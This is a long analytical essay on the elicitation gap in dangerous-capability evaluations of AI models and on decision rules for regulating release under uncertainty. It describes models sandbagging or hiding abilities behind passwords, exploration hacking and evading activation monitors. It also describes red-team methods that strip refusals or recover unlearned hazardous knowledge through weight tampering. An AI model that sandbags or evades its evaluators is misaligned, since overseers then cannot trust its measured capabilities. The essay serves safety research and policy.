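### Gaps that somebody later closed

These studies measure each gap as the difference between two scores a model achieved. If a model scores 40 and another team later gets it to score 52, the first test understated it by at least 12 points. If it could have reached 60 with a method nobody has tried, the true gap was 20, but the published figure is still 12. If no second team tries, no gap is published, just as none would be for a model that could not have scored higher.

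This makes each measured gap a minimum, but the average of those gaps could still be larger than the next model's gap. Researchers are more likely to return to a test that looks badly designed, as Glazunov and Brand did with CyberSecEval 2, and they probably write up large gains more readily than failed attempts. Large gaps may therefore be overrepresented, even though each measurement may be too low. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and anyone using these gaps to set an upper limit has to account for both.

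The size of the gap also varies by task and over time, so a measurement from one test in one year is a poor guide to other tests or to the next year's models.

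## Can anyone put an upper limit on the gap?

The test's maximum score always limits the gap, since a model that scores 40 on a 100-point test can't have a gap of more than 60. But to show that the model falls below a threshold of 50, a developer has to show that the gap is less than 10, and researchers disagree about whether testing could ever show this.

Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can put an upper limit on the gap as long as testers judge a model by its observed behavior. Other researchers agree that nobody can set a limit on what a model might do with every method ever invented, but think testers can sometimes set one on what a particular attacker could get out of it for a while. Still others would accept a probability instead of a firm limit.

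### Why a limit may be out of reach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes only that elicitation match what a motivated bad actor would do. It still finds "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation is enough, because there is always some way to improve a model's performance on a task.

Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from what they read during a task. A model that is half-competent at each skill an attack requires may fail a separate test of every skill, then learn what it lacks during a long real attack. Testers can't easily predict whether it would.

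A regulator might instead try to get a limit from past gaps. Suppose somebody has measured the gaps of 19 earlier models, and the largest was 9 points. If the new model's gap comes from the same pool, each of the 20 gaps is equally likely to be the largest, so the new one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 9 points. That would make 9 points a usable 95% limit, whatever the shape of the distribution.

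Estimating an upper limit from past models requires deciding which ones to include, a difficulty statisticians call the reference-class problem. The gaps measured so far run from almost nothing to nearly the whole scale. A developer would like to include the models with small gaps, a regulator might insist on those with large ones, and the new model differs from all of them. Each measured gap is only a minimum, so the largest true gap may be bigger than any on record.

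### Limits for a named attacker

Thresholds for misuse raise the narrower question of how much a certain kind of person could get out of the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, distinguishes this from the question of what the model itself might do. "Human-bounding" elicitation establishes an upper limit on what a person could achieve by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building scaffolds around it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation establishes an upper limit on what the model might do if something in real use brings out behavior that never appeared in the tests.

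To put an upper limit on what human attackers can do, the developer has a red team stand in for them and shows that the team is at least as capable. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber all the terrorists combined, and each is probably more skilled. The argument is based on comparing labor and skill, so the developer doesn't need to know the model's true ceiling.

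A stronger team can still miss something that a weaker attacker finds by luck. Suppose the team has a 90% chance of finding a trick that unlocks a dangerous ability, and each of 50 lone attackers has a 1% chance. If the searches are independent, the chance that the team misses the trick and at least one attacker finds it is about 4%. That risk may be acceptable, but the 90% is a guess.

The comparison also gets harder as the attacker gets stronger. Barnett and Thiergart note that the upper limit of a hostile state's abilities is classified, so testers have little to compare themselves with. They add that such a state may not use a model that is no better than its own experts, unless the model makes attacks possible at a much larger scale.

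Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to estimate an upper limit on what a specific kind of attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained the model until it almost never refused a harmful request. For biology they gave it specialist data and practice at searching the web, and for hacking they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

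The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about as well as o3 on outside tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The hacking scores hardly changed. Without hints, every model failed every simulated network, and none of the other methods the team tried added more than four points.

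Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their estimate might be too low. Their hacking data included no previously unknown flaws in real software, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker could put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. Many of the hacking failures also came from general mistakes, such as mismanaging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and a better scaffold might fix some of them. Their estimate is a reasonable upper limit on what a well-funded attacker could do with the methods of August 2025.

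### When testers can do more than the attacker

An upper limit is easier to defend if testers can change the model and the attacker can only type prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning brings out more than prompting. They used 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, that researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt-based attacks and six that altered the model's weights or internal activity.

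On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack. AISI then ran its own unpublished prompt attacks, which most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as those on 60 of the 65 versions.

This is about as close as anyone has come to finding an upper limit by experiment, but the limit is loose. One version answered 26% of the biology questions correctly after unlearning, 28% under the best prompt-based attack and 66% after tampering. A regulator who took 66% as the limit for ordinary users would overestimate what the known prompts could do by 38 percentage points.

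The 65 versions also amount to fewer than 65 independent tests, since nearly all of them were snapshots from eight training methods applied to one model. And the ordering reversed on the original Llama model, which hadn't been trained to forget anything. The best prompt-based attack on that model reached 75%, and the best tampering attack reached 71%. The four-point difference may be noise, but it could mean that fine-tuning is a better guide to suppressed knowledge than to what a good prompt adds to an ordinary model.

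### Limits on the model itself

Misuse limits don't help if the worry is a model that acts on its own. Redwood Research breaks the argument for a limit in that case into separate claims, so that a critic can attack each one.

The simplest version uses a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to go along with any request. The developer lists reasons such a model might still underperform, such as sandbagging, an aversion to causing harm, or a habit of imitating how a human would do the task, and argues that helpful-only training has removed most of them. That is plausible for an aversion to harm, which would show up on many tasks where training could correct it, but much less plausible for a model that sandbags only on the few tasks that matter most.

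The developer therefore also has to argue that this kind of sandbagging is unlikely. It might show that the model can't work out how to sandbag, that the model's scores fit the trend from earlier models, or that the model fails hard questions more often than easy ones. When the essay appeared, Redwood Research thought models could barely do the reasoning that sandbagging requires. The first kind of evidence gets weaker as models improve, and the other two are of little use for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, such as fooling a monitor that reads the model's internal activity.

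If sandbagging can't be ruled out, the developer can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. This works only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalizes that underperformance, and the penalty changes the model's behavior.

Even the first condition can fail when there are few tasks. Suppose ten dangerous tasks are split at random into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one. There is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test half, so the model is never trained on it. A model might also notice that it didn't write the demonstrations it is copying, imitate them faithfully, and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers.

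The second condition fails when people can't provide or recognize a good answer. Barnett and Thiergart make the same objection, that testers can train a model on known kinds of security flaw but have no examples of a kind that nobody has discovered. Even when people can do both, a model may do worse by copying them than by using methods that suit it better. Redwood Research mentions AI agents that called a task's scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did.

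Whether the third condition holds is an open empirical question. Redwood Research expects that a few examples would usually be enough, because "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson. But training would penalize a model only slightly if it rarely sandbags, so it might not remove the habit. When training rewards good attempts, a model could also avoid making any, which researchers call exploration hacking.

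### Hiding an ability and trying to get it back

Researchers can check some of these claims by hiding a known ability in a model and seeing whether elicitation recovers it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, and could measure how much there was to recover by testing the models with it.

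Fine-tuning worked very well with good demonstrations. On tasks with long answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model left performance below the ceiling regardless of their number, which is a problem for testers who have no better expert to copy. Rewarding correct answers without demonstrations recovered most of the coding ability but did much worse in mathematics, where the locked model's attempts were so poor that there was little to reward.

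In a small-scale experiment, models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. This suggests that how easily a hidden ability can be recovered depends partly on how researchers hid it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test run at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. After it gained permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly.

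Its fine-tuning was better than that score suggests. One demonstration of the tested task recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. The team missed one of them, called Oak, because Oak sandbagged only on a hacking test that required tools, and the team ran out of time to train on tasks of that kind. Training Oak on other tasks did not raise its hacking score. The other model underperformed on many tasks, and training on nearly any one of them improved its performance on the rest.

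Fine-tuning also raised some honest models' scores, by 10 points in one case, so the team couldn't treat a jump as proof of sandbagging. This is a problem for catching deceptive models but less of one for measuring the gap, because a higher score narrows the gap whatever caused it.

Later results are less encouraging about fine-tuning. According to Taylor and colleagues, Hofstätter and colleagues built a tougher lock for *The Elicitation Game* (2025) with circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing on a chosen topic. Fine-tuning still recovered hidden abilities, but directly adjusting the model's internal activity failed on the tougher lock. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried a wider set of methods on the same locked models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. One was their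 own, which retrains only a few of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. The table gives the models' accuracy after each method, in percent. Base models have not been trained to follow instructions, and instruct models have.

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
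| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Full fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked base model and well on the circuit-broken one, while solved examples did the reverse. A tester with a new model doesn't know whether it has a lock, let alone which kind, and so can't tell which method will work. Testers could try every method, but the best result any of them got on the last model was 39%.

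The results also depended partly on luck. Niyigaba and colleagues instructed a model to underperform, then fine-tuned it five times with the same recipe. Its accuracy on a set of science questions averaged 77%, with a spread of 32 points between runs. A developer who ran the recipe once could easily have got a result far below the average.

### What recovery rates carry over to

A developer might be tempted to use these results as a correction factor. If a method recovered 90% of the hidden ability in locked models, the developer could divide its own model's score of 40 by 0.9, get about 44, and claim the model is safely below 50.

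Oak shows the problem with this. The password raised its hacking score by 13 points, and a single demonstration raised it by about 35. By the usual calculation, the demonstration recovered more than 250% of the capability the researchers had hidden. The password had never unlocked everything the model could do, so a recovery rate of 100% would have meant only that the testers had matched the best performance already seen.

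Redwood Research points out that this applies to every such experiment, because researchers can't hide an ability they don't know how to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise meant their locked models to test for abilities that some prompt could reveal, and warn that the results may not cover what new tools or further training would add. Real sandbagging may also be harder to undo than a lock that researchers installed by hand. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models and one team of testers, and give no statistical guarantees.

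The studies are still useful for ruling out methods. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, a null result from that method is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

### Forecasts in place of limits

Some test designers think they could forecast the gap, though they couldn't guarantee an upper limit. Testers would measure how a model's score rises with the money, staff time and computing they spend on elicitation, and estimate how fast the techniques are improving. If the model scored 44 after a million dollars of elicitation, they could then estimate its score at ten or a hundred times that spending. The parties could agree in advance to treat the model as dangerous if the top of the estimate's 95% range reached 50.

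Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing. A curve fitted to AISI's hacking results in early 2025 would have been nearly flat, and badly wrong for models released a year later. Fitting a new curve for each model would fix that mistake, but it wouldn't help with a technique that nobody has thought of, because there is no past spending on it to fit.

Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, have an answer to Knight's worry about cases too unusual to have known odds. You can ask someone how much they would pay for a ticket that returns $100 if the gap is 10 points or more. If they would pay up to $20, they put the probability at 20%. A regulator who refuses to name a number still has to decide whether to allow the release, and that decision implies one. If wrongly releasing a model is ten times as bad as imposing needless safeguards, releasing it makes sense only if the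 chance that it has reached the threshold is below about 9%.

The Bayesians are right that a number is always available, but the developer and the regulator may have very different ones. Suppose both think that the chance of a gap falls off exponentially with its size, but the developer expects an average gap of 4 points and the regulator expects 10. The developer puts the chance of a gap of 10 or more at 8%, and the regulator puts it at 37%. If a month of extra work then raises the score from 40 to 43, both know that the gap was at least 3. On that fact alone, the developer's estimate rises to 17% and the regulator's to 50%, which leaves them slightly further apart. The month's work could bring their estimates together only if they agreed on how likely it was to uncover any remaining ability, and nobody knows that either.

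Weather forecasters earn trust with a track record, since people can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they say 30%. A track record for forecasts of elicitation gaps would reveal errors in only one direction. If someone later gets a higher score than the forecast allowed, the forecast was too low. If nobody does, the forecast may have been accurate or far too high, and nobody can tell which because part of the gap may still be undiscovered. A regulator could use the record to catch overconfident forecasters, but a developer could never use it to prove that a forecaster was too cautious.

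### One score, several attackers

Suppose the developer fine-tunes its model on the dangerous task, and the score rises from 40 to 46. Then 46 is a fairly good upper limit for someone who can only type prompts into the developer's own service, and it leaves 4 points to spare. However, the best evidence for this comes from one small model.

A group that steals the weights can fine-tune the model too, so for that group 46 is a lower bound. The developer would have to argue, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, that its own data, skill and budget were better than the group's. That claim is believable if the thieves are amateurs, but less so the more money they have. If the thief is a state, outsiders have no good way to check the claim.

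For a model acting on its own, what we can conclude from the 46 depends on the task. If people can demonstrate the task well, training the model on it gives strong evidence against simple kinds of sandbagging. If the model might be better at the task than anyone who could teach or grade it, 46 is again only a lower bound.

All of these limits go out of date as methods improve. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short, stable periods and repeating the tests for each one, so the developer can respond if the score jumps. That requires the weights to stay on secure servers. OpenAI can rerun its tests on gpt-oss whenever a better technique appears, but it can't take back copies people have already downloaded.

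## What can a rule rest on when no probability is agreed?

Suppose a law lets a developer release a model only after proving that its latent capability is below 50. If the model scores 40, the developer must prove that the elicitation gap is less than 10, but nobody can set an upper limit on the gap except against weak, well-defined attackers. If the model scored 20, the developer would still need a limit, though 30 would be enough. Read strictly, the law bans the model whatever its score.

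The law could instead let the developer sell the model until a regulator proves that its latent capability is 50 or more. But the regulator can't measure the gap either, so it could prove this only with a run in which someone gets the model to 50, and that person may be a criminal. Until then the model would stay on sale, whether it scored 5 or 49.

So a burden of persuasion by itself works as a ban if the developer bears it and as a permit if the regulator does. Without an actual demonstration, the test score doesn't change the outcome.

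A lower standard of proof helps only if both parties' estimates fall on the same side of it. In the earlier example, the developer put the chance that the model had reached the threshold at 8%, and the regulator put it at 37%. If the developer only has to show that the model is more likely than not below the threshold, it wins on either estimate. If it has to show this with 90% certainty, it wins on its own estimate but loses on the regulator's, and the two still have to argue about the gap.

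The ban also has a practical limit. Nobody would apply it to a toy model that can barely write a sentence, because nobody believes such a model has a gap of 50 points. It applies to models close enough to the threshold for a credible gap to put them over it, which are unfortunately the models the law is meant for.

Regulators and researchers can adopt a rule like this without noticing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes how medical researchers start from the hypothesis that a new treatment and the usual one work equally well, and recommend the usual one if the trial doesn't reject that hypothesis. A trial too small to detect a difference therefore leads to the same advice as a large trial that found none.

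Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, describes a case where the default favored permission. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to discuss terrorist attacks on nuclear facilities in its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. In that part of the analysis, the risk was in effect treated as zero.

To avoid both outcomes, a rule has to depend on something a party can show. A developer can show how far the score fell below the threshold, how hard it tried to raise the score, and which safeguards it runs. None of these proves that latent capability is below 50, so lawmakers need a reason to accept them as enough. Since about 1950, decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose an action without knowing the odds.

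### Three actions and two possibilities

In this example, the developer can release the model openly, release it with safeguards, or withhold it. The dangerous ability is either present, meaning latent capability is 50 or more, or absent. The losses below are made up and include both harm to the public and lost benefits. Withholding a harmless model therefore causes a loss, and so does withholding a dangerous one, since someone might steal the weights.

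| Action | Loss if the ability is present | Loss if it is absent | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90 |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Withhold | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

A developer can make some choices without probabilities. If one action is at least as good as another in both columns and better in one, the developer should prefer it, and Manski reports that decision theorists agree on this much. Here no action meets that condition, so the developer has to weigh one column against the other.

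The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The developer's three options have worst losses of 100, 20 and 15, so it withholds the model, which limits the loss to 15. The statistician Abraham Wald defended this approach in 1950 for cases where the experimenter has no prior probabilities.

Minimax regret instead picks the action whose largest regret is smallest, where an action's regret is its loss minus the loss of the best action for the true state of affairs. If the ability is present, the best action is withholding, with a loss of 10, so the regret is 90 for open release and 10 for safeguards. If the ability is absent, the best action is open release, with a loss of 0, so the regret is 5 for safeguards and 15 for withholding. The largest regret is 90 for open release, 10 for safeguards and 15 for withholding, so the developer releases the model with safeguards.

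The two rules differ because even the best action has a loss of 10 when the ability is present. Maximin includes that unavoidable loss for every action, while regret leaves it out. If the best action had the same loss in both columns, the rules would lead to the same choice.

The answer is also sensitive to how well the safeguards work. If the loss from a safeguarded release with the ability present rose from 20 to more than 25, minimax regret would favor withholding. If it fell below 15, maximin would favor safeguards as well. The argument then moves from what the model could do to how much harm gets past the safeguards, which testers can study directly. (They study it by attacking the safeguards, though, and an attack that fails leaves some of the same doubt as a capability test that fails.)

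### A range in place of one probability

Someone willing to name a probability p that the ability is present can skip these rules and compare expected losses. These are 100p for open release, 5 + 15p for safeguards and 15 − 5p for withholding. Open release has the smallest loss if p is below about 6%, safeguards if p is between about 6% and 50%, and withholding if p is above 50%.

A regulator who can't name a single probability may still know a range it falls within. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this bounded uncertainty and contrasts it with pure uncertainty, where nobody can say anything useful about the odds. For example, he suggests regulators might put the chance of catastrophe from a pandemic or climate change between 2% and 30%, with no idea where in that range it lies.

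Applied to the model, that range gives these expected losses:

| Action | If the chance is 2% | If the chance is 30% | Worst in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 2.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Release with safeguards | 5.3 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Withhold | 14.9 | 13.5 | 14.9 |

Comparing expected losses doesn't settle the choice. At 2% the developer should release openly, and at 30% it should add safeguards.

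The economist Milton Friedman shared the Bayesian view that a decision always implies a probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, for example about cars and strange noises, but that this doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. Similarly, a regulator who picks 16% because it is the middle of the range has a probability without knowing the odds.

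The regulator could also treat all the possibilities as equally likely, which is called the principle of insufficient reason. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the example supports him. If the regulator lists two possibilities, that the ability is present or absent, the chance that it is present is 50%, and safeguards and withholding tie at 12.5. If it instead lists three, a gap under 10 points, a gap of 10 to 20 and a gap above 20, that chance becomes two thirds, and withholding becomes the better choice. The result changes even though the regulator has learned nothing new and has only divided the same possibilities differently.

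Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out a rule that uses the whole range of probabilities. They start from Daniel Ellsberg's experiment with two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each color, and the player doesn't know the mix in urn B. The player bets on a color and wins $100 if a ball of that color is drawn. People typically don't care which color they bet on, but they prefer to bet on urn A.

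No single probability explains this preference for urn A. If the player thinks black has less than a 50% chance in urn B, red must have more than a 50% chance, so a bet on red from urn B should be more attractive than any bet on urn A. Gilboa and Schmeidler propose that the player has a set of probabilities in mind. Someone who thinks urn B could hold anywhere from 30 to 70 black balls might value each bet at its lowest expected payoff, which is $30 for either color from urn B and $50 for urn A.

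Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if they had a set of probability distributions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across that set. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either. For example, someone betting on the color of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of two colors can choose a color by tossing a coin, which guarantees a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix.

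For the model, the set of probabilities is the range from 2% to 30%, and the last column of the table gives the worst expected losses. Safeguards have the smallest, at 9.5, and remain the best choice as long as the top of the range is between about 6% and 66%. If the range runs from 0% to 100%, the rule becomes ordinary maximin and the developer withholds the model.

Test results can matter under this rule because they can move the ends of the range. If exhaustive elicitation left the score at 40, a regulator might reasonably lower the top of the range from 30% to 10%. If the top fell below 6%, the developer could release the model openly. But Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine the range, and no formula converts months of elicitation into percentage points, so people have to agree on that conversion.

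### Objections to maximin

The most obvious complaint about maximin is that it ignores benefits. If open release of a harmless model brought a gain of 1,000 instead of a loss of 0, the worst loss from open release would still be 100, and the developer would still withhold the model. Sunstein thinks removing every worst case associated with AI would also remove extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Earlier, in *Maximin* (2020), he wrote that the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, but he made an exception for some cases, including those where nobody can assign probabilities.

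Maximin can also exhaust a budget. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, some of which have a 90% chance of occurring. Preventing each one is expensive. If the society follows maximin, it spends its money on the catastrophes first and may have nothing left for the likely hazards. A regulator that had to guard against every dangerous ability nobody had ruled out would face a similar problem.

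Defenders of maximin mostly limit it to certain conditions. The philosopher John Rawls thought it made sense under three: the chooser can't assign probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst result of the other options. Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited precautionary principle in environmental policy. Economists objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure uncertainty, because risk aversion is an attitude to known odds, but can succeed when people know a range of probabilities.

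A rule can rest on an agreed range of probabilities when the same choice is best across the whole range. In the example, if everybody accepts that the chance lies between 2% and 30%, safeguards have a lower expected loss than withholding the model at every point in that range. Withholding would have the lower expected loss only if the chance were above 50%, which nobody believes.

Sunstein himself advises asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what is lost by avoiding it. Open release instead of safeguards saves at most 5 and risks an extra 80, so the developer gives up little by ruling it out. Withholding instead of safeguards lowers the worst loss only from 20 to 15, and adds 10 to the loss if the model is harmless. With these numbers, answering his questions leads to safeguards without anyone naming a probability, but it does require rough agreement about how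 bad each outcome is.

A harder objection to answer is that maximin depends entirely on which worst case someone lists. Suppose a critic adds a third column, in which the model lacks the dangerous ability and would have helped doctors contain an epidemic. Withholding it then causes a loss of 40, and the other losses are the same as for any harmless model. The worst loss from withholding is now 40, so under maximin the developer switches to safeguards, even though the evidence about the dangerous ability hasn't changed.

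Gardiner would admit only "realistic" threats. Sunstein points out that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic already knows something about its probability. Puppe and Schlag (2006) found that if every outcome in one state is worse than every outcome in the other states, a chooser can ignore that state without breaking the standard axioms for maximin. Their result has a counterpart for minimax regret. A regulator therefore can't always rely on the axioms to decide which disasters to take seriously.

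Manski notes that decision theory assumes the chooser can list every possible state and does not deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analyzing the risks of frontier AI, argues that this is a particular problem in the field because nobody has yet imagined many of the possible benefits and harms.

### Objections to regret

Minimax regret takes benefits into account, since a missed gain is a regret. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which options are included. Suppose the table also includes deleting the weights, with a loss of 0 if the ability is present, because nobody can steal them, and 40 if it is absent. The developer would not choose deletion under this rule, since its worst regret is 40. But deletion lowers the best possible loss with the ability present from 10 to 0, which raises the worst regret of safeguards from 10 to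 20. The worst regret of withholding is still 15, so the developer now withholds the model because of an option it has rejected.

Maximin and expected loss don't have this problem. A lawmaker who wanted to use regret could fix the set of options in the law, but a developer and a safety campaigner would then have good reason to fight over which options to include.

The best defense of the rule is that its result is never far from the best possible. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that a decision with a small maximum regret is close to optimal whatever the truth is. With the original three options, the loss from choosing safeguards is at most 10 more than the loss from the best choice. That limit is useful to someone who will have to explain the decision afterward.

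Minimax regret also usually favors a mixture when a planner can give one treatment to some people and another to the rest. In the example, giving 75% of users the safeguarded model and the rest nothing reduces the worst regret from 10 to 7.5. *Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* uses this idea to propose that regulators let companies sell a new drug to part of the market while evidence builds up. For AI models, the calculation holds only if harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so it fails if one capable attacker among the 75% can do all the damage.

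One reason for caution about the regret rule is that Leonard Savage, the statistician usually credited with it, had turned against all minimax rules by 1971. According to Sadler's *Minimax and the value of information* (2015), Savage proposed regret because ordinary minimax could lead people to ignore even extensive information, but Parmigiani suggested in 1992 that minimax regret has the same flaw. In the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics and recommended personal probabilities instead.

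The objection that maximin ignores information matters a great deal for capability tests. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves that in the problems it studies, where even unlimited data would leave the answer open, a maximin planner keeps the status quo regardless of the data. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) explains that a maximin chooser ignores the data because it has to allow for the possibility that they are worthless. The paper argues for minimax regret because that rule also penalizes ignoring data that might have been informative.

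That preference doesn't help much with the table above. A null result can't remove the column in which the ability is present, so the worst regrets are 90, 10 and 15, and the developer adds safeguards, whether the model scored 5 or 40. Only a score of 50 changes the answer, by removing the column in which the ability is absent. A lower score can affect the decision only if people let it change something else, such as the range of probabilities they consider credible.

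### One action for every credible estimate

Sometimes the parties don't need to agree on an estimate, because every estimate in the range leads to the same action. Sunstein describes a simple version called break-even analysis. If a cybersecurity regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even without a more precise estimate.

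*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) turns this into a general test. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, the assessor asks whether the same permissible action is justified under each. The test is meant for AI systems that judge people. For example, if a system predicts that an applicant will soon leave, an employer might take that as a sign of poor diligence, though the same data would fit someone with a bad manager. More data of the same kind can't separate the two explanations, so the employer has to find other evidence, narrow its use of the prediction, or stop relying on it.

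The same argument applies to capability tests, because a score of 40 is also consistent with more than one level of true capability. The developer's estimate of 8% and the regulator's estimate of 37% are both credible. At 8%, the expected losses are about 8 for open release, 6 for safeguards and 15 for withholding. At 37%, they are about 37, 11 and 13. Safeguards have the lowest expected loss at both estimates, so both sides should choose them and don't need to resolve their disagreement. After the extra month of work that moved the estimates to 17% and 50%, safeguards are still the best choice for the developer, and for the regulator they tie with withholding.

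The agreement depends on the losses as well as the probabilities. If the loss from needless safeguards were 8 instead of 5, the developer, at 8%, would prefer open release, while the regulator, at 37%, would still want safeguards. A developer could reopen the dispute by claiming that safeguards are expensive. An auditor can check that claim, because it concerns money and computing.

Even when the estimates favor different actions, they may all rule out another. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on the theory of choice, calls a preference for one option over another "objectively rational" if the option does at least as well under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if it does at least as well in the worst case. If the estimates range from 2% to 30%, releasing the model with safeguards is objectively better than withholding it, but only subjectively better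 than open release, which does better at 2%. A regulator could tell the developer that nobody's estimate supports keeping the model off the market, but would have to defend requiring safeguards as a precaution.

Mukundan and colleagues argue that an institution should not break such a deadlock by picking the most convenient interpretation. In hiring, they think the institution should bear the doubt, because an applicant may be unable to disprove a claim about their character. It is less clear who deserves that protection when a developer wants to release a model. The developer has a commercial interest in treating the ability as absent, and the people who would be harmed if it were present have even less access to the evidence than a rejected applicant.

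The test is least useful when there is no middle option. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce filters or access checks on the copies, so it must either release them openly or withhold them. With the losses in the table, open release is better only when the probability is below about 14%. The developer, at 8%, would publish the weights, and the regulator, at 37%, would forbid it. Maximin and minimax regret would both lead to withholding, and so would judging each action by its worst expected loss over the range from 2% to 30%. But the developer has no reason to accept any of these rules if it trusts its own 8%, so the law has to state in advance whose judgment prevails.

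## Can a safety margin cover a gap of unknown size?

A law can settle that dispute in advance by setting a pass mark some distance below the threshold. The developer and the regulator can then both check the score without having to agree on the odds. A guard band's width is based on a measured error, but this distance can't be, so whoever writes the rule has to choose it some other way.

Choosing a margin still requires estimating how likely gaps of different sizes are. To keep the chance that the gap exceeds the margin to 5%, the developer, which expected an average gap of 4 points, would want a margin of about 12. The regulator, which expected an average of 10, would want about 30.

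### Ways to build a margin without a measured error

The simplest margin is a lower trigger on the same test. The developer leaves the threshold at 50 but has to act at a score of 35 or 45. This is easy to run and check, and the only hard part is picking the trigger.

A developer can also test for something easier than the danger itself. Suppose a score of 50 on the full test means that a model can carry out a week-long attack on a company's network. The developer writes warning tasks that each take an expert a few hours, and acts if a model solves half of them. The model that scored 40 on the full test might solve 70% of the warning tasks, so the developer would act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a checkpoint like this for its two thresholds on AI research, the lower of which was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic considered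 it enough to show that a model could not yet complete a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours.

Easier tasks do not protect against a fault that affects easy and hard tasks alike. If the scaffold hides error messages, the same model might solve only 30% of the warning tasks, too few to trigger the alarm.

The remaining method measures the distance in training compute. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of compute adds 4 points to the score. A model at 40 then needs two and a half doublings, or about 5.7 times as much compute, to reach 50. A developer that wants a sixfold buffer sets the trigger at about 39.7, the score from which a model would need six times as much compute to reach 50, so the model at 40 trips it. If each doubling adds only 3 points, the trigger rises to 42.2 and the same model passes. A developer therefore can't turn a sixfold buffer into a pass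 mark until somebody has measured how the score rises with compute.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic adopted a compute buffer in the first version of its policy in September 2023. The policy's next level of danger covered models that could do certain harmful things either immediately or after further work costing less than 1% as much as their training. This definition already allowed for the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew at the time, which it counted as further work.

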